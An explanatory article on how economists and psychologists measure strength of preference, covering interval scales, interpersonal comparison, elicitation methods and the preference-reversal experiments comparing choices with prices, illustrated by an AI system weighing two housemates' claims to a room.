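# Constructed preferences and the measurement of how much people care

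## What strength of preference is and how it is measured

Strength of preference is how much a person prefers one option to another, as opposed to which of the two they prefer. Economists and philosophers also call it intensity. People appeal to it to settle everyday disputes ("you have it, you care more than I do"), and economists and psychologists have been trying to measure it for about a century. It now matters for AI too, because a system that serves several people at once has to trade off their wishes. Measuring it is difficult because people tend to give different answers about how much they care when the question is asked in different forms.

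In an invented example, Ana and Ben share a house that an AI system helps them run. Ana wants the one free room as a study, Ben wants it as a music room, and they have told the system to favour whoever cares more. This is stake weighting, which gives a person's preference more influence on a shared decision the more they care about the outcome. The system asks each of them to rate how much getting the room matters from 0 to 10, and Ana answers 9 and Ben 6. If it had instead asked for the most each would pay to get their way, Ana would have said $80 and Ben $300. Ana therefore gets the room if the system uses the ratings, but Ben gets it if the system uses the prices.

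There are several possible explanations for this. Ben may have more money, so that he gives up fewer other pleasures by spending $300 than Ana does by spending $80. Ana may give nines freely. The price question may have distorted Ben's answer, say by making him think of what rehearsal rooms rent for. It is also possible that neither of them cared by any definite amount before being asked, and that each question led them to construct a different answer. The first two explanations are problems of comparing two people, but the other two would be problems even when measuring how much one person cares.

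AI systems already make decisions like this when asked. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three language models two users' ratings of five options and asked for one joint recommendation. In the main cases, two standard rules pick different winners. One picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest. If the two users rate one restaurant 10 and 3 and another 6 and 6, the first restaurant wins on the total and the second on the lower rating. When the request left open who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models still named a single option in 93 to 98 per cent of these cases. Du's ratings were invented and came with a stated guarantee that the scale meant the same thing for both users, which Ana and Ben do not have.

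### Order and strength

If Ana prefers hot chocolate to coffee and coffee to tea, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that any function *u* works as long as *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B) exactly when she prefers A to B. Economists call these numbers ordinal, and the size of the gaps between them has no meaning.

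A strength of preference needs gaps that do mean something. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, use the example of a person who prefers hot chocolate to coffee more intensely than tea to herbal tea. That sentence compares one pair of drinks with another pair. To turn such comparisons into numbers, the person must be able to tell, for any four options *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, whether the step up from *x* to *w* is at least as large as the step up from *z* to *y*. The answers must also fit together well enough for some function *u* to satisfy the following:

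the step from *x* to *w* is at least as large as the step from *z* to *y* exactly when *u*(*w*) − *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*).

The mathematician Franz Alt proved one of the first theorems of this sort in 1936. Even when such a theorem applies, the numbers are not unique. Replacing *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, multiplies every difference by *a*, so all the comparisons between steps stay the same. Similarly, the step from 10°C to 15°C equals the step from 20°C to 25°C, and converting to Fahrenheit changes all four numbers but keeps the two steps equal. A scale on which differences have meaning but the zero and the unit are arbitrary is called an interval scale.

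Economists long disputed whether anyone could observe such differences. Vilfredo Pareto mentioned comparisons between steps in 1909 but put them aside as too imprecise for science. When Oskar Lange revived them in 1934, R. G. D. Allen objected that acts of choice could never express them, and that only introspection, or asking others about theirs, could support them. The objection has some force, since watching Ana take the hot chocolate shows which drink she chose but not how strongly she preferred it. Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend the view that choices can express such comparisons. Choices between gambles offer one way to compare the steps. If Ana is indifferent between coffee for certain and an even chance of hot chocolate or tea, and we assume that she weighs outcomes by their probabilities, then coffee lies halfway between the other two in her preferences.

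Suppose all this succeeds, and the system has a sound interval scale for Ana and another for Ben. Ana prefers the study to the music room by 4 units on her scale, and Ben prefers the music room to the study by 3 units on his. These numbers don't show that Ana cares more, because the unit of Ben's scale is arbitrary. Multiplying his numbers by ten would describe him just as well, and his preference would then be 30 units to Ana's 4. Comparing strengths between people therefore requires a common unit, which we can't get by measuring each person more carefully.

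In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) start from a 1957 remark by the theorists Luce and Raiffa, who could find no "outside thing" against which to measure two people's scales. Caradonna and Raines propose counting utilities as comparable when they have a common unit. In the simplest example, the unit is a good, and *t* extra units of it raise everyone's utility by exactly *t*, whatever else each person has. Money is the obvious candidate, but it qualifies only if neither Ana's nor Ben's willingness to trade other things for money depends on how much money they already have. Even then, the paper concludes only that a planner may justifiably treat the differences in their utility as lying on one scale. It does not claim that a dollar gives Ana and Ben the same satisfaction, and it notes that economists have little justification for comparing people by the standard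 money measures of utility.

### The ways of asking

An elicitation method is a task researchers use to get someone to express a preference. The simplest is choice. For example, a researcher offers Ana a study or a music room, and she picks one. Choices can have real consequences, which gives people a reason to answer honestly, but a single choice shows only which option someone prefers, not how strongly.

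Asking people for a price measures strength of preference as an amount of money. Willingness to pay, or the buying price, is the most a person would give to get something: "What is the most you would pay to have this room as your study?" Willingness to accept, or the selling price, is the least they would take to part with it: "If the room were already yours, what is the least you would take to give it up?" Researchers often use the selling price as the cash equivalent, the sure sum a person says is worth exactly as much to them as the option. Buying and selling prices can differ for ordinary reasons, such as when a person with no savings cannot offer much for a room but can turn down a large sum for it.

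Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected willingness to pay from annotators, the people whose judgments of AI outputs developers use to train a model. Annotators usually just pick the better of two answers, and Whitfill and Slocum object that correcting dangerous medical advice then counts as one win, the same as tidying up a phrase. They chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, on their assumption that a dollar is worth the same to a person however many they have. They also divided each annotator's figures by that annotator's standard deviation. This stops annotators who name large sums from dominating the data, but it would also erase a real difference between an annotator who cares a great deal about everything and one who cares little. Losing that difference matters less for their purpose than it would for Ana and Ben, because they treat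 the preference to be served as the developer's alone.

In matching, the person fills in a missing value so that two options become equally attractive. For example, Ana might be asked to complete the sentence "A study of ten square metres with a window is as good as a windowless one of ___ square metres." If she writes 16, she is saying that the window is worth six square metres of floor to her. A cash equivalent is also a matching answer, where the missing value is a sum of money.

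In a rating task, people give a number or mark a position on a scale in answer to a question such as "From 0 to 10, how much do you want the study?" Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2013) used a finer scale in *Beyond choice*. Each of 138 people made 100 choices between pairs of lotteries, and for every pair they dragged a button from the middle of a bar towards the lottery they preferred, a little way if it seemed only slightly better and to the far end if it seemed very much better. The answers bunched just past the points where the wording on the screen changed from "slightly better" to "better" and from "better" to "much better", so the labels had some effect on the numbers. Butler and colleagues intended the bar for comparing one person's answers across related decisions and were not interested in the absolute values. Whitfill and Slocum raise another objection to short rating scales, which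 is that nothing makes the steps equal, so an answer rated 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1.

People who use AI agents mostly write down what they want instead of doing any of these things. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people conveyed their preferences better through choices than through written prompts, and as few as two choices matched the predictive value of a prompt. Many of them misjudged which method worked better and opted for the less accurate one.

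### Procedure invariance

Decision research has more than one working definition of "prefers". According to Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992), researchers take a person to prefer A to B if the person chooses A over B, or if the person sets a higher selling price on A. Procedure invariance is the assumption that equivalent elicitation methods yield the same order of preference. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2006) states that, under this assumption, if a person prefers A to B, the cash equivalent of A should exceed that of B.

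Weighing is a case where the assumption holds. The comparison with weighing comes from Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic, and Slovic repeated it in 1995 in *The Construction of Preference*. To find the heavier of two objects, we can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance and see which side sinks, which resembles choice. We can also weigh each object separately on a sliding scale, which resembles matching. The object hangs at a fixed distance *l* from the pivot, and we move a counterweight *c* along the other arm until the beam is level. If the object weighs *w*, the beam levels when the counterweight is at distance *d* = *wl*/*c*. A larger *w* means a larger *d*, so the object that sinks on the pan balance also needs the counterweight further out. The two devices agree because both respond to the object's weight, which it had before anyone weighed it. If they disagreed, we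 would suspect that one was faulty and could use a third device to find out which.

A person's answers vary even when the question stays the same, but that alone does not violate the assumption. Butler and colleagues describe a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered a man a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a sum that they varied. They offered each sum 14 times. He never accepted when the prize was 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents, but for some prizes in between he accepted only some of the time. Variation like this is random noise, which averages out over repeated answers, unlike systematic error, which pushes answers in one direction.

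Procedure invariance fails when the method systematically changes the order of preferences, as when people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Asking directly about strength of preference does not solve the problem. In *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) got different rankings of the same kind of gambles from attractiveness ratings, buying prices, selling prices and direct judgments of strength of preference.

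Ana and Ben do not violate procedure invariance, because Ana favours the study whichever question she answers, and Ben favours the music room. Procedure invariance requires only that different methods put one person's options in the same order. For stake weighting, the methods must also give the same size of difference between options, and those sizes must be comparable between people. A failure of invariance is still a problem for stake weighting, because a method that is unreliable about which option someone prefers is a doubtful guide to how much they prefer it.

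### Three umpires

How to interpret the disagreement between methods depends on what a preference is. Slovic quotes a baseball story that Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler told in 1990 to illustrate three views. Three umpires describe how they call pitches. One says he calls them as he sees them. He represents the view that values exist, like body temperature, and that people perceive and report their own as best they can, perhaps with a bias. Another says he calls them as they are. He represents the view that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. The last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them". He represents the view that people commonly construct their values and preferences while someone is eliciting them.

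How an AI system should measure Ana's preference depends on which view is right. If she knows how much she wants the study the way she knows that seven eights are fifty-six, any clear question will do, provided she answers honestly. If her caring is like a temperature, the system needs a more accurate measure, and it may be able to find out which way each question biases her answer and correct for it. If her preference had no strength until she was asked, the system is helping to produce the strength it reports, and there is no earlier figure to correct towards. Tversky and Thaler thought this last view best fitted the research they reviewed.

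Slovic's 1995 article argues that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, rather than merely revealing them. He applies this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and gambles. A settled liking for coffee over tea may well fall outside the claim. In the harder cases, he says, people use shortcuts to reach an answer rather than reading it off a master list. They may start from a number at hand and adjust it, let the most important attribute decide, drop features that the options share, ignore small differences, or bring in a new consideration that favours one side. Because the task affects which shortcuts people use, even someone careful and sincere can give different answers to two equivalent questions.

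Slovic draws a practical consequence from the philosopher Douglas MacLean's work on informed consent in medicine. Doctors who want to respect a patient's autonomy lay out the options and leave the decision to the patient. But if the patient's preference takes shape while the doctor explains and asks, the doctor has helped shape it and cannot claim only to have left the decision to the patient. MacLean advised doctors to shape preferences consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules for doing so. A system that asks Ana and Ben how much they care would be in much the same position.

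Answers that shift with the question do not prove that people lack stable underlying preferences. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues studied people who stated preferences between apartments by both choosing and rating, and whose two sets of answers disagreed. The attribute a person judged more important had a greater effect on choices than on ratings. Yet a model in which people change their strategies or the weights they give to attributes between tasks could account for many features of the data while the underlying utilities stayed the same. If so, someone who knew how each method distorted the answers could work back to a single set of utilities. Philosophers disagree about whether such a stable set always exists.

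## Experiments that compare choosing with pricing

Gambles are convenient for testing procedure invariance because a few numbers describe each one completely, and the same person can choose between two of them and later price each one. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, ran such a test for ten weeks on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer, a computer screen and a roulette wheel. Anyone could play, and the 44 people who finished at least one game included seven casino dealers, a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot.

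One of the pairs they faced was this:

| Bet | Probability of winning | Prize | Probability of losing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | 11/12 | 12 chips | 1/12 | 24 chips |
| $-bet | 2/12 | 79 chips | 10/12 | 5 chips |

A P-bet offers a high probability of a modest prize, and a $-bet offers a low probability of a large one. The two bets here have the same expected value, or average result per play over many plays, of 9 chips. The calculation is (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 for the P-bet and (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) ≈ 13.2 − 4.2 = 9 for the $-bet.

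If procedure invariance holds, a player who prefers one of these bets should both choose it and set a higher price on it. Slovic reports that players chose the two bets about equally often but set the higher selling price on the $-bet about 88 per cent of the time. Of those who chose the P-bet, 87 per cent set a higher price on the $-bet. Psychologists call it a preference reversal when someone chooses one option but puts a higher price or rating on the other.

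The other favourable pairs gave similar results. Across all ten favourable pairs, players chose the P-bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 per cent) they later priced the $-bet higher. The opposite reversal was rare. Players chose the $-bet 255 times and later priced the P-bet higher in 25 of those cases (10 per cent).

The pricing rules gave players a reason to price bets honestly. A player named the lowest price at which she would sell a bet, and the dealer spun the wheel to generate an offer. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold at the offer, and otherwise she played the bet. Suppose a bet is worth 9 chips to her. If she asks for 12, she misses an offer of 10, which she would rather have than the bet. If she asks for 6, she may have to sell the bet for 7, less than it is worth to her. Asking for 9 avoids both mistakes. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described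 this procedure in 1964, and researchers still use it.

Players might still have overpriced the $-bets out of a habit of bargaining, or because they had come to gamble and did not want to sell. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked this with ten unfavourable pairs, the mirror images of the favourable ones, for which the price was usually a sum the player would pay the dealer to avoid playing. A player who wanted to gamble would offer little. But in 85 of the 112 cases (76 per cent) in which players had chosen the $-bet over the P-bet, they later offered more to avoid the $-bet. This count leaves out about a third of the unfavourable pairs, mostly because players had put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other.

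The stakes were real but modest. The original report records 5-cent chips in 32 of the 53 completed games and 25-cent chips in only 3, although Slovic's later account values each chip at 25 cents. At 5 cents a chip, either bet in the example was worth 45 cents on average.

### The experiments of 1971

The casino game followed up earlier laboratory work. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had predicted the effect from earlier evidence that people's choices between bets depend mostly on the probabilities, while the prices they put on bets depend mostly on the sums at stake. They designed pairs of bets to produce the effect and tested them in three experiments.

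In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between imaginary bets and set selling prices about an hour later. Of these students, 127 (73 per cent) priced the $-bet higher every time they had chosen the P-bet. After each choice, the students rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had picked, on a four-step scale from "slight" to "very strong". These ratings did not predict reversals. The average rating for a chosen P-bet was 3.10 out of 4 when the student later priced the $-bet higher, and 3.06 when the student did not. If people reversed only when they barely cared, the ratings before reversals would have been lower.

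The second experiment used buying prices and 49 pairs of bets, again without real play. Reversals in the predicted direction were less common than with selling prices, and opposite ones were more common. The students had set selling prices for $-bets that averaged $3.56 above expected value, whereas buying prices averaged a few cents below it. The higher frequency of predicted reversals with selling prices is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, the standard account on which people weigh the utility of each outcome by its probability. The theory allows some reversals with buying prices, because paying for a bet lowers every outcome by the amount paid, but none with selling prices.

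In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic instructed 14 men individually, played the bets for money, and had each man make every choice and set every price three times. Before each final answer, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to reconsider. Six of the men still priced the other bet higher every time they chose a P-bet, and five did so some of the time.

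| Experiment | People | Price asked | Stakes | P-bet chosen, $-bet priced higher | $-bet chosen, P-bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, first | 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 1971, second | 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 1971, third | 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets | 44 | Selling | Real | 81% | 10% |

*Each percentage is a share of the occasions on which people chose the bet named first.*

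Could random noise produce these figures? Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of the idea. Suppose that a person truly prefers the P-bet with probability *p*, and that this preference is the same in both tasks. The person misreports it with probability *r* when choosing and *s* when pricing. Someone will then choose the P-bet and price the $-bet higher either by preferring the P-bet and making an error only in pricing, or by preferring the $-bet and making an error only in choosing. The probability of this is

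*p*(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *s*),

and the probability of the opposite reversal is

*pr*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*s*.

To fit the data from the three experiments, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to lie between 0.27 and 0.32. No value of *p* works, because *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half. The model comes closest to fitting at that value, but then both kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment, the predicted kind made up 42.5 per cent of all responses and the opposite kind 3.1 per cent.

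Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed 11 of the 14 men and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Their last resort was a money pump, a series of trades that drains money from someone with inconsistent preferences. For example, a player might choose the P-bet but price it at 9 chips and the $-bet at 14. The experimenter sells him the $-bet for 14 chips, lets him swap it for the P-bet he likes better, and buys the P-bet back for 9. The experimenter now has both bets and 5 of the player's chips, and can start over. Six of the men changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. One man explained that his view of the $-bet had changed when he priced it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

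### Attempts to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that reversals, if genuine, threatened the assumption that people choose by maximising anything. In 1979 they published experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they began with a list of thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts. They added special incentives, controlled for the order of the tasks and for changes in people's winnings during the experiment, let people say they were indifferent, and tested whether people were bargaining when they set prices. One concern on the list was that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, so economists ran the sessions. Grether and Plott were surprised to find that reversals persisted.

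Kim and Hoffman (2018), in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, report that Grether and Plott found reversals in 56 per cent of P-bet choices and 11 per cent of $-bet choices. Other economists tried stronger incentives. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the payoffs and made one bet in each pair pay more on average than the other. Reilly put the money on a desk in front of the participants and increased the possible losses. He found a somewhat lower reversal rate than Grether and Plott did, but it was still substantial.

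Kim and Hoffman let 42 participants watch ten plays of each bet before deciding anything, while 35 others went straight to the tasks. Of those who chose the P-bet and priced the two bets differently, 9 of 16 (56 per cent) reversed without the demonstration and 7 of 26 (27 per cent) reversed with it. The drop is large but rests on very few people. Opposite reversals stayed rare and were still less common than predicted ones. Kim and Hoffman also cite a study by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer in which people saw the bets played after each round of decisions, and opposite reversals became more frequent. Experience of outcomes may therefore change the direction of the inconsistency without removing it.

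Early experiments with trading and money pumps still found preference reversals. Knez and Smith let participants trade bets in an experimental market, and Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien ran a money pump on people whose answers were inconsistent. According to Slovic, the first to eliminate reversals were Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, and Cox and Grether a few years later. Both studies used market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

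*The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) helps show which of these factors mattered by comparing a market with an individual task. The market was a second-price auction, in which the winner trades at the next-best bid instead of their own. In the first round people reversed as usual, whether or not money was at stake. After five rounds their bids generally agreed with their choices, and predicted reversals were no longer more common than opposite ones. People who set prices individually, under rules like those in the casino, started with similar results, but by the fifth round their results differed from the auction's, so repetition alone was not enough to produce the auction's effect.

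People can evidently learn to give consistent answers, but it is less clear what they learn. The player who prices the P-bet at 9 chips and the $-bet at 14 can escape the money pump by lowering his price for the $-bet, raising his price for the P-bet, or choosing the $-bet instead. Any of these changes would make him consistent and end the penalty, whether or not it fits how he felt beforehand. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, also raise the possibility that market prices shape people's bids.

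### What a reversal implies

A reversal can arise in two ways, and they have different consequences for measuring how much someone cares. The derivation needs only a little notation. Let ≻ mean "is preferred to" and ~ mean "is exactly as good as", and let *C*(P) and *C*($) be the cash equivalents a person states for the two bets. A reversal consists of two observations:

P ≻ $ and *C*($) > *C*(P).

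If procedure invariance holds, each stated price really is as good to the person as the bet, so *C*(P) ~ P and *C*($) ~ $. We also assume that people prefer more money to less. Putting these together gives

*C*(P) ~ P ≻ $ ~ *C*($) ≻ *C*(P).

Preferences are transitive if, whenever someone prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. At the prices from the money pump, 9 chips are as good as the P-bet, and 14 chips are as good as the $-bet. Someone who prefers the P-bet to the $-bet would then, if their preferences were transitive, have to prefer 9 chips to 14, but they prefer 14 to 9. Anyone who reverses must therefore have intransitive preferences, or give prices that violate procedure invariance, or both.

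If the preferences are intransitive, the person may be reporting them accurately in both tasks. Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden helped to develop, allows this because it holds that people give extra weight to large differences between what they get and what they could have had. When people choose between the $-bet and a modest sure sum, the largest difference comes from taking the money and missing the big prize, so they lean towards the bet. When they choose between the P-bet and the same sum, the largest difference comes from losing the gamble and missing the sure sum, so they lean towards the money. They can therefore prefer the $-bet to the sum, the sum to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. No set of numbers could represent such preferences, because the number for each option would have to be larger than itself. If procedure invariance fails instead, the person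 may have a consistent ordering that at least one of the tasks distorts.

### Adding a sure sum

Tversky and colleagues separated these possibilities in their 1990 article by adding a sure sum *X*, fixed in advance, and asking people to choose between it and each bet. The cases that help are those in which *X* falls between the person's two prices. For the player who chose the P-bet but set prices of 9 and 14 chips, let *X* be 11. His prices imply that he would rather have the $-bet than 11 chips, and 11 chips rather than the P-bet. Four combinations of actual choices are possible:

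| $-bet or 11 chips? | P-bet or 11 chips? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet | 11 chips | Intransitive preferences |
| 11 chips | 11 chips | $-bet overpriced |
| $-bet | P-bet | P-bet underpriced |
| 11 chips | P-bet | $-bet overpriced and P-bet underpriced |

In the top row he chooses the $-bet over 11 chips, 11 chips over the P-bet, and the P-bet over the $-bet. These choices are circular even if we ignore his prices. In the other rows his three choices fit a single order, but at least one price conflicts with them. For example, if he takes 11 chips over the $-bet, his choice implies that the bet is worth no more than 11 chips to him, which conflicts with his price of 14.

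People in this experiment reversed their preferences at the usual rate, between 40 and 50 per cent. Slovic reports that only 10 per cent of the reversals were intransitive. Nearly two-thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the $-bet, and the rest involved underpricing the P-bet. Tversky and colleagues explained the overpricing by arguing that prizes count for more in pricing than in choice because prizes and prices are both sums of money.

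The same reversals occurred without any gambling. When participants chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, they took the earlier payment 74 per cent of the time. When they named the smallest immediate payment they would accept in place of each, they put the higher price on the later payment 75 per cent of the time. Over half the answers were reversals, and overpricing of the later payment was again the main source. So a peculiarity in how people handle probabilities cannot be the whole explanation.

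### Values inferred from repeated choices

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, came to agree with much of the 1990 diagnosis but had reservations, one of which concerned the payment rule. Participants whose answers counted for real played either the bet they had chosen or the bet they had priced higher. Only the order of the two prices affected what they received, so they had no financial reason to get the amounts right. This makes it risky to call an amount too high or too low.

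Their other reservation was that one fixed sum can miss a person's intransitivity. Suppose someone prefers the P-bet to the $-bet but is indifferent between the P-bet and £6 and between the $-bet and £7. This person's choices form a cycle only when the sure sum is between £6 and £7. If the experimenter offers £5 or £9, the choices look transitive. The range differs from person to person, so a sum chosen in advance will fall inside it for only some people.

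A fixed sum can also make transitive people look intransitive if their choices are noisy. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who are all, on average, indifferent between the two bets and value them equally, but whose choices about the $-bet vary more. When the alternative is a sure sum somewhat above that shared value, each person chooses the $-bet with probability 0.27 and the P-bet with probability 0.07. The circle that matches the usual reversal then has probability 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, about 0.126, and the opposite circle has probability 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, about 0.026. We should therefore expect 12 or 13 people to show the first circle and two or three to show the second.

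To get around both problems, Loomes and Pogrebna offered many sums and repeated every choice. In their first experiment, 101 people chose between a $-bet (a 0.3 chance of £40) and each whole number of pounds from £4 to £12. They faced each choice four times, with other questions in between, and did the same with a P-bet (a 0.7 chance of £15). The number of times someone took a bet gives an estimate of the sum at which they would take it half the time. For instance, a person who took the bet in 18 of the 36 choices gets a value of £8. Each person also chose directly between the two bets eight times. Only 10 people had inferred values that contradicted the majority of their direct choices. Nine of the contradictions were in the usual direction, so there may be some real intransitivity, but the largest was £1.50.

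The second experiment added a valuation task. Its 184 participants considered a $-bet with a 0.25 chance of £50 and a P-bet with a 0.8 chance of £12. Besides making repeated choices, each person stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider, under rules that rewarded accuracy. To make this task as much like choosing as they could, Loomes and Pogrebna avoided all mention of buying, selling or price, started the slider at zero for every bet, and mixed the valuations in with the choices.

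When values were inferred from choices, 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. When the median of each person's stated values was used instead, 118 of the same people reversed, 117 in the usual direction. In 85 cases, the person valued the $-bet at more than £12, the most the P-bet could pay, yet chose the P-bet all eight times. The average value of the $-bet was £18.32 when stated and £6.55 when inferred from choices. For the P-bet, the averages were £8.87 and £8.18. This supports the view that reversals come mainly from overpricing the $-bet, though people here also slightly overpriced the P-bet, whereas Tversky and colleagues had found some underpricing.

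Each task gave orderly results on its own. People who stated high values for one $-bet also stated high values for another, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 means that two measures rank people identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated). But the correlation between stated and inferred values of the same $-bet was only 0.17.

The most worrying result for stake weighting concerns the gap between a person's values for the two bets, which is the closest thing in this experiment to a strength of preference. People who stated a large gap for one pair of bets also tended to state a large gap for another pair (a correlation of 0.89), so the stated values alone would seem to measure something stable about each person. Yet the correlation between the stated gap and the gap inferred from the same person's choices was 0.005. That figure is probably lower because the sure sums ran only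 from £4 to £11, so the choices could not separate people whose values lay beyond either end. Even so, a system that favoured whoever stated the larger gap would have done little better than chance at picking the person whose choices implied the larger gap.

### Noisy preferences

Noise might still explain reversals in a way the 1971 model did not allow. According to Loomes and Pogrebna, MacCrimmon and Smith suggested that someone unsure what a bet is worth has more room to guess high for a $-bet. In the Las Vegas pair, a price of 30 chips would be absurd for the P-bet, which can pay only 12, but just generous for the $-bet. Neither bet leaves much room for guessing low. Uncertain people could therefore price the $-bet higher without a settled view that it is worth more. The 2017 data fit part of this explanation, since the values people stated varied much more from one occasion to the next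 for the $-bet than for the P-bet. But Loomes and Pogrebna argue that if noise around one underlying preference were the whole explanation, taking the median of several answers should have greatly reduced the reversals, and it did not.

*Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* concludes that random variation in preferences can produce the lopsided pattern only under assumptions that are hard to justify. Shi (2025), in *Preference Uncertainty*, tested this explanation more directly by letting people reveal when they were unsure. In choices between a bet and a varying alternative, participants could pay a small fee to pick an option themselves or let a computer pick at random for free. People should be willing to pay mainly when they have a clear preference. Shi used the answers to estimate how likely each option was to be chosen, then simulated the experiment a million times to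 see how many reversals uncertainty alone would produce.

Most participants chose somewhat randomly, but their choices also depended on the elicitation method. A further analysis, which included Loomes and Pogrebna's data and used several standard mathematical models of noise, found that noise alone could not explain the reversals. So if a system asked Ana for a price ten times and averaged her answers, the average would still contain any distortion that pricing introduces every time.

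### Which task is right

The words "overpriced" and "underpriced" only describe prices relative to choices, though they can make prices seem biased. Slovic points out that they do not imply that choice shows the true preference. Loomes and Pogrebna, who call themselves "agnostic" on the question, use choices as the baseline because most formal theories of decision start from comparisons between two options.

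In the second experiment of 1971, people chose the P-bet 73 per cent of the time when the $-bet carried the larger possible loss, and 34 per cent of the time when the P-bet did. The size of the losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio between the two prizes affected which bet people priced higher, but had almost no correlation with which one they chose. Someone who cares about both prizes and losses should presumably consider both in each task. If so, people neglected the ratio between the prizes when choosing and the size of the losses when pricing.

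Expected value also doesn't show whether choices or stated prices give the right value for a bet. The $-bet in Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment paid £12.50 on average, almost exactly halfway between the £6.55 that people's choices implied and the £18.32 they stated. A person may reasonably value the bet above or below £12.50 because they enjoy or dislike risk.

The high rates of reversal also depend on which gambles were used. Lichtenstein and Slovic looked for pairs that would produce the effect, and gave both bets in a pair nearly equal expected values so that a fairly small distortion could change their order. A person choosing between a good job and a terrible one would probably pick the good one and price it higher too. But a distortion too small to change the order can still change the size of the gap between two options. If pricing nearly triples the apparent value of one option,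 as it did for the $-bet, it will exaggerate how much a person prefers that option, even when there is no doubt that they prefer it.

People respond to the sure sum *X* by making another choice, so including it can show that prices disagree with choices, but not that the choices are right. A system that needs to predict what Ana would pick has good reason to rely on her choices. If it needs to know how much she cares, these experiments give it no similar reason to prefer either choosing or pricing.

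## Experiments that change only the form of the answer

Reversals come mainly from people overpricing $-bets relative to their own choices. Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for why naming a price has this effect, one about the units of the answer and the other about how people choose.

### Answers in the same units as the prize

According to the scale compatibility hypothesis, an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Slovic's reasons are that converting a probability into a sum of money takes extra mental work, which people may do badly, and that a question about money draws their attention to the sums on offer. When people price an attractive bet, they seem to start from the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of missing it, but they adjust so roughly that the starting point still affects the price. In the Las Vegas pair, they would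 start from 79 chips for the $-bet and only 12 for the P-bet.

If shared units cause reversals, prizes that are not money should produce fewer of them. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this with six pairs of bets, three with cash prizes and three with prizes such as a week's pass to every cinema in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. As predicted, reversals fell, from 41 per cent with cash to 24 per cent with the other prizes. But more than half of the reversals remained, so either people were converting these prizes into dollars before pricing the bets, or something else also causes reversals.

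The compatibility hypothesis also predicted the reversals that Tversky and colleagues found with delayed payments, where people overpriced the larger, later sum. *Diagnosing the causes of intertemporal preference reversals* (2022) found similar rates of reversal but reached a different conclusion about their causes. People overvalued both payments relative to their choices, and many of their choices were intransitive. Compatibility between prices and payments can't easily explain intransitive choices, because people make them without naming a price.

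A more drastic test has people answer without naming an amount of money. Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021), in *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, had 30 students set selling prices on 120 bets. Another 29 students ranked the same bets in sets of six, from most to least wanted. Everyone then chose between the bets in pairs. In both groups, a student's evaluations affected their pay only through how they ordered the bets, so the financial incentives were the same.

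| How people evaluated the bets | P-bet chosen, $-bet evaluated higher | $-bet chosen, P-bet evaluated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling price | 46.8% | 5.0% |
| Rank | 8.6% | 46.4% |

*Each percentage is a share of the occasions on which people chose the bet named first.*

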